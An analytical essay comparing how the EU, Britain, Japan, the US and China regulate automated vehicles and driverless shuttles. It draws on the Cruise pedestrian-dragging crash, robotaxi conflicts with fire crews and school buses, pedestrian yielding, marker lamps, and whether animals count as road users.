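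This review comes close to type approval for a small group of vehicles, because a public authority examines the evidence before sale and limits where the vehicles may drive. But the review depends on whether a vehicle has a steering wheel, which is a poor indicator of how well it drives.

NHTSA relies mainly on investigations and recalls for everything else. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its work following up crash reports under the standing order contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary programme wasn't enough.

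US states decide whether the shuttle may use their roads. In California, the company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and for deployment, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Texas had few such requirements until a 2025 law required companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. States can't set their own vehicle safety standards on subjects a federal standard already covers, so a future federal driving standard could reduce what states can require.

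Congress could change much of this through two bills that Covington listed as pending in late June. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and let companies remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give the agency one year to decide on each exemption request.

### China

From 1 July 2027, the shuttle must meet GB 44721-2026, China's mandatory standard for automated driving systems, before it can go on sale. Like R185, the standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. SESEC describes three layers of checks.

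1. Company review: reviewers examine whether the company can manage safety from design to the end of service.
2. Safety file: they then audit the documents about this particular shuttle, including its hazards and test results.
3. Third-party tests: independent testers check the shuttle in simulation, on a track and on public roads.

Each layer can reveal faults that the others miss. A well-run company might submit a persuasive file and still have a shuttle that stops too late for a child in a track test. Testing is the clearest difference from GTR 26, because the GTR 26 draft let each country choose whether to run its own tests, while China has made independent testing compulsory and added scenarios based on Chinese traffic. A foreign company could probably reuse much of its evidence from R185, but it couldn't rely on a European approval, because China isn't a member of the 1958 Agreement.

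The standard also has more detailed rules than the UN text on informing users. The company must explain the system's limits in the manual and on dashboards, websites and elsewhere. This matters most for Level 3 cars, whose users have to know when they may look away.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would add another test. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that under Article 96, when the company applies to produce or import the shuttle, a qualified institution would test whether the shuttle obeys traffic rules. The public could comment until 26 September, but the draft isn't law yet.

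Because the shuttle has no driver, the draft would also make its manufacturer or importer responsible for nearly all its traffic violations. This would give the manufacturer a good reason to fix a fault that makes every shuttle roll through the same stop sign, but it could also make the manufacturer too cautious. For example, a shuttle might stay stuck behind a parked van because passing would mean crossing a solid line.

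In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court advised courts to decide compensation after a crash under the Civil Code and existing traffic law. An injured pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the vehicle caused the crash.

For now, Chinese cities control most driverless services through their own rules on tests and demonstrations. Shanghai's latest rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle, though the city can approve one officer for every three vehicles. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the company has to send staff to it within 15 minutes. These conditions deal with problems that an assessment of the vehicle alone would miss, but they make a small service expensive.

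### Older rules that assume a driver

A shuttle with no driver's seat can break older vehicle rules even if it drives perfectly. A rule might require a brake pedal, or a warning light that the driver can see. Regulators have to decide which of these requirements also protect passengers and which only help someone drive.

The UN reviewed all its vehicle regulations for automated driving systems. By June 2026 its experts had submitted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations, according to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The June voting list from the Council of the EU included the regulations on braking, steering, mirrors and bus construction. One amendment, UNECE's *UN R79* (2025), would let authorities approve the steering of a vehicle without manual controls.

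Some vehicles have both an automated mode and ordinary controls. Proposed wording for one of the older regulations, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would apply the usual requirements to them when a person is driving and the requirements for automated vehicles when the system is driving.

Work remained after the June vote, including on crash protection and on lamps that identify automated vehicles. The experts concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might eventually need their own category. That would suit the company's shuttle, since rules written for family cars or city buses may be a poor match for it.

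In the United States, researchers examined 81 federal safety standards and published the results in four volumes, the last in December 2025. NHTSA is now amending the standards a few at a time. By the end of June 2026 it had proposed changes to five:

| Standard | Why it assumes a driver | Proposed change for vehicles without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | The driver needs to see which gear is selected | No gear display |
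| No. 103, defrosting, and No. 104, wipers | The driver needs to see through the windscreen | Exempt from both |
| No. 110, tyres | A label goes on the "driver's side" | The label goes on the left |
| No. 135, brakes | The driver brakes by hand or foot | No pedal or lever, but the same stopping distances |

The brake proposal is a good model because it keeps the result that protects people and drops only the requirement for a pedal. Other changes are harder. NHTSA's plan would change the wiper rule only for vehicles without outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen, since a camera also needs clean glass. The agency is also studying whether an airbag could injure a child sitting in what would have been the driver's seat, and how to protect passengers in reclined or rear-facing seats.

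In January 2026 NHTSA also asked the public to identify "vestigial" requirements, which cost money but no longer make vehicles safer. It noted in the Federal Register (2026) that many standards suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. The UN changed many regulations at one session, while NHTSA has to propose each change and consider comments on it. NHTSA's process is slower, but it lets outsiders object to each change.

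Once the US standards no longer require manual controls, the shuttle won't need an exemption, so NHTSA will lose its chance to review the evidence before sale. The agency should therefore have its new driving requirements ready before it finishes changing the standards. Otherwise, the shuttle could go on sale with less federal scrutiny than it faces today.

### The routes compared

R185 should reduce repeated work in the EU, Britain and Japan, because one authority's approval of the driving system will be accepted by the others that apply the regulation. It won't replace Britain's authorisation or the local permits in Germany and Japan, which depend on the service and the streets it uses. That division seems sensible, because a Dutch engineer can assess a shuttle's brakes but will know less than local officials about the streets it will use in Fukui.

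| Market | Who decides | On what evidence | Before or after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | Safety management audit, safety documents and tests | Before |
| Germany, in addition | A state authority, for the operating area | Suitability of the route and technical supervision | Before service starts |
| Britain | The transport secretary, with separate permits for pilots | Type approval, the Act's safety test and the responsible company's fitness | Before use as a self-driving vehicle |
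| Japan | The transport ministry for the vehicle, and the prefecture's commission for the service | National safety standards, then a plan for the service | Before service starts |
| United States | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if the vehicle needs an exemption; states for road use | Objective tests, or a case for an exemption | Mostly after; before for exemptions and many state permits |
| China, from July 2027 | The industry ministry, with local authorities for services | Company review, safety file and third-party tests | Before |

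## Driving behaviour that the standards leave out

R185 specifies what every approval authority must examine, so a Japanese authority can accept a Dutch approval, and an investor can tell that two companies have passed the same kind of review. Critics object that this gives a company good reason to spend money on whatever the authority examines, and less reason to improve anything else, such as how its cars behave around a fire engine or a family waiting to cross the road.

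### Why a standard describes only part of driving

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how organisations classify things, wrote in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every standard and category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They thought this was unavoidable but never neutral. One of their cases is a list of nursing tasks drawn up at the University of Iowa so that hospitals could compare, count and pay for nursing work. The list made much of that work visible, but tasks missing from it became harder to justify to hospital managers.

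Robotaxi companies may neglect driving behaviour that nobody measures. A city or an investor can compare two companies by their crashes per million miles, but nobody publishes a number for how often a car confuses the people around it, so a company whose cars often do this loses little. A better standards committee couldn't fix this completely, because a list of measures that covered everything about driving would be too long to use for comparisons.

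*How Can We Know a Self-Driving Car Is Safe?* (2021) draws on Jack Stilgoe's interviews with 50 people who develop or study self-driving cars. Some treated safety as a number that would reassure the public, while others cared more about how engineers design and test a system. In workshops, members of the public also wanted to know what the cars were for. Stilgoe concludes that asking "how safe is safe enough?" leads to asking what the cars are safe enough for, and for whom.

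The argument is hard to disprove because every standard leaves something out. A bad outcome supports it only if the rules omitted the behaviour, not if a company broke a clear rule.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then dragged her at up to roughly 7 mph as it pulled over. She survived with severe injuries.

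Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the system had failed to detect where the woman was and had misidentified both the part of the car that hit her and the car's position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions of that kind.

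Philip Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her. One of the robotaxi's cameras had her legs partly in view while the car dragged her, but the system didn't recognise them. Koopman also argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting her, and that Cruise could have made its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

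The robotaxi was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this condition in terms of reducing "the risk of a crash" and doesn't mention people who are already hurt. By that definition, pulling over looks like an improvement, because a car standing in a traffic lane at night might cause another crash.

Cruise's design was mainly at fault, because J3016 doesn't require a car to pull over and Cruise could have kept its cars still after a collision. J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition also contributed, because it focuses on preventing the next crash and not on protecting anyone who might be under the car. The draft of R185 fills most of this gap by requiring the car to stay where it is after a collision. Cruise's system detected that it had hit something, so a rule covering every kind of collision would have stopped it from moving. The rule wouldn't help if a car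 failed to detect the collision.

A crash count also describes this event poorly, because it would record one injury crash that began with a human driver's mistake, but not that the robotaxi stopped and then made the injuries worse.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's remote assistance contractors apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's own crisis team had to work it out early the next morning, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). When Cruise met several authorities that day, its staff played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it.

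On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledged. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and "an 'us versus them' mentality with regulators", among other failings. The firm also represented General Motors, Cruise's main owner. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions, although Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

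Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. Cruise already had a duty to report, so this part of the case was a failure to follow the rules and is little evidence of what standards omit.

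### Robotaxis and emergency crews

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in its way. Some cars blocked fire engines and others drove into emergency scenes. State regulators still voted 3–1 on 10 August to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine on an emergency call collided, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

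The federal crash-reporting order doesn't cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching anything. A car that shuts down outside a fire station even counts as having reached a minimal risk condition, because it has come to a stable stop. In 2023, traffic law required vehicles to make way for fire engines, but no vehicle standard required manufacturers to show that their systems could do so.

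R185 and its draft guidance go further. Under a UK proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a system would need ways to detect and follow instructions from road safety agents, such as police officers. The instructions might be to move out of the way or avoid a particular road, and could come through sirens, lights, spoken messages or written signs. Since July 2026, a California law has also required companies to clear their fleets from an area within two minutes if emergency officials ask.

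A manufacturer may rely on remote workers to follow such instructions, but this can cause delays when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. There were so many requests that the answers came late, and some robotaxis stood still in traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

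It is sensible for a single car to ask for confirmation, and a test of one car wouldn't have revealed the problem. Type approval assesses a type of vehicle, but this failure depended on how many cars were on the road and how many people were available to help them. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an "emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would fill a gap in the standard, though an authority would also need to know how many remote workers a company employs.

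### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by Waymo's robotaxis since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district reported more violations after Waymo's December recall, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

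The rule was clear in this case, but Waymo's cars broke it because their software didn't apply it correctly, and testing didn't catch the fault. The violations weren't crashes, so injury statistics wouldn't have revealed them. Bus cameras installed to catch human drivers recorded them instead.

R185 requires a system to obey traffic rules, but that might not prevent a similar mistake abroad. Many European countries let traffic pass a stopped school bus, sometimes only at low speed. A European authority might not think to test for another country's stricter rule, even though that country has to accept the authority's approval. The importing country could reduce this risk by publishing a list of its unusual traffic rules for manufacturers to test against.

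### How cars yield and hesitate

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied videos people had posted online of Waymo's cars and Tesla's supervised system. They looked at yielding, in which two road users work out who goes first. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when someone else had yielded to them.

In one video, a family is waiting to cross a residential street. The car slows and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family steps into the road, the car starts to move, and they jump back. Someone in the car calls out an apology and explains that the car is driving itself.

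Drivers and pedestrians constantly communicate through movement. In *Designing Motion* (2023), Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen describe five elements of this: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A driver who slows early is offering to let someone cross, and one who edges forward is asking to go. In one video, an automated car seemed to offer to let people cross and then withdraw the offer, although its software may simply have been waiting for them to keep still.

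The videos are good evidence of how these misunderstandings happen, but not of how often, because people are more likely to post a strange incident than an ordinary drive. Tesla's system also had a supervising driver, and both companies have since changed their software.

R185's ban on unreasonable disruption of traffic could apply to a car that stops for 11 seconds beside people who have waved it on. Such a stop isn't the "normal interaction" that the UK's proposed guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow. An authority would be unlikely to call a single stop unreasonable, but 10,000 robotaxis that each made ten a day would cause about 300 hours of pointless waiting daily.

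The standard's clause covers hesitation but sets no limit on it and provides no way to count it. A manufacturer could count how often people wave its cars on, or how often a car starts moving just as someone steps out. The European Commission has proposed guidance that would require tests to include a broad range of real behaviour by other road users (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That would help if the people in the tests were free to wave, hesitate and change their minds.

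### Lamps that show when a car is driving itself

A marker lamp, usually blue-green, shows people outside the car that the automated driving system is on. R185's drafters left signals to other road users for a later phase, and a UN group on lighting is writing a separate regulation for the lamps. In an October 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan set out requirements for lamps at the front and rear, with side lamps optional. The lamps would stay lit without flashing, but a lamp would go out while the turn signal on its side was on.

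Japan cited surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany in which about 70% of people wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a car was driving itself. Experts may be less keen on this, since in British surveys that Stilgoe reported, 87% of the public but only 44% of experts agreed that it should be clear to other road users.

A survey of 4,865 people in 26 Chinese provinces, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also asked how they would react:

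| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Support marker lamps | 83.6% |
| Accept a higher vehicle price | 26.1% |
| Pedestrians who would hesitate on seeing an automated vehicle | 72.3% |
| Cyclists who would slow down | 78.1% |
| Drivers who would change lanes to keep away | 64.0% |

These results show that people want the lamps, but not that the lamps make roads safer. Seeing a lamp may lead a cyclist to slow down and avoid a crash, or a driver to change lanes suddenly and cause one. People also don't always do what they say in surveys. Filming traffic around cars with and without the lamps would provide better evidence.

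The lamp also wouldn't have helped the family in the video much. It would have shown them that software was in control, but not whether the car had detected them or was going to wait. It would be more useful to a police officer who sees someone at the wheel watching a film, because the officer could tell whether that person was breaking the law. Japan gives enforcement as one of its reasons.

There is no common rule for lamps that signal automated driving, and agreeing on one is difficult. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the lamps' turquoise colour and suggested consulting the UN body responsible for road traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under draft wording listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. A driver who crosses a border might then wrongly assume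 that a car without a lit lamp has a human driver.

### Whether animals are road users

The proposal that GRVA's experts postponed in May 2026 came from Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with how AI affects animals. It would have included animals in R185's definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). One of the draft's annexes describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts also asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects.

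The insect question shows that the wording needed limits, but those limits didn't have to exclude dogs. A regulation could set a minimum size, or cover only animals that the car's sensors can reasonably detect. The experts' first reply was stronger, because a manufacturer that follows the annex has to consider animals whether or not the definition includes them.

Three later proposals would change the guidance instead:

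- One would interpret "other road user" to include "sentient entities" that can't be expected to follow traffic rules, such as children and animals (GlobalAutoRegs). The safety case would have to allow for their less predictable behaviour.
- Another would add animals to the examples used in designing test scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs).
- The third would list animals and children as safety-relevant objects, including when they are "under the vehicle carriage" (GlobalAutoRegs).

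The third proposal seems the most useful, because it would also protect people. In October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco killed a well-known neighbourhood cat called KitKat. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it pulled away. City supervisors considered a resolution asking the state to let counties regulate robotaxis, according to No Kill Advocacy Center's *A driverless vehicle killed a San Francisco cat*. A sensor that checks under the car before it moves might save a cat, a toddler or someone trapped underneath, like the woman in the Cruise crash.

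Counting animals as road users in every respect would be harder to justify. A robotaxi that braked as hard for a squirrel as for a child could injure its passengers or the driver behind. A narrower duty to avoid animals when it is safe would better fill the gap in the definition. Large animals need attention anyway, since hitting a deer can kill people in the car.

### How far the UN rules answer the criticism

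Defenders of R185 can point out that it mostly specifies outcomes. A ban on unreasonable disruption can apply to a blocked fire engine, a dark junction and a confused family, even if its drafters never thought of them. A fixed list of tests would be more exposed to Bowker and Star's criticism, because a company's system could pass every test and still behave badly in situations the tests don't cover.

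According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters' list of topics missing from the first version included remote assistance, signals to other road users and connectivity by May 2026. The experts, at least, have not forgotten these subjects. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework that should change as evidence from the road accumulates.

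Manufacturers have to report crashes, failed fallbacks and performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk, but they may not have to report a blocked street. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed in May 2026 that a performance problem should be reportable only if its frequency and severity make the risk unreasonable. This would keep out trivial reports, but if each company judges its own incidents, 55 separate obstructions by several companies might never reach the authority as one problem.

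Being able to amend R185 helps only if someone collects the evidence for an amendment. Authorities should accept reports from fire departments, schools and transport agencies, and require companies to count long unplanned stops. Counting them would be cheap, because the companies' cars already record where and when they stop.

### Who bears the risk

Pedestrians have to share the street with robotaxis whether or not they choose to ride in them. When the EU was drafting its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the tests focused mainly on how a vehicle behaves around other vehicles, even though the rules also covered city streets full of pedestrians and cyclists.

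Waymo's published record is reassuring for pedestrians as a whole, because its cars injured far fewer of them than human drivers would have. But a rise in injuries is easy to miss if it affects only a small group. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers would injure 1,000 pedestrians, 10 of them in wheelchairs, and robotaxis would injure 500, 20 of them in wheelchairs. Total injuries would halve, but the risk to wheelchair users would double. After a tenth of that distance, robotaxis would have injured about two wheelchair users and human drivers about one, which is far too few to prove that the risk differs.

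In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children much more often than adults. These were research models that worked from camera images, so a particular robotaxi may not have the same fault. Given this risk, an authority should ask for detection results for each group of pedestrians and run track tests with child-sized dummies and dummies in wheelchairs, without waiting for crash statistics.

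A patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi wouldn't appear in crash statistics, even if the delay proved fatal. The authority could count that harm only if the ambulance service recorded the delay and its cause, and the authority asked for the records.
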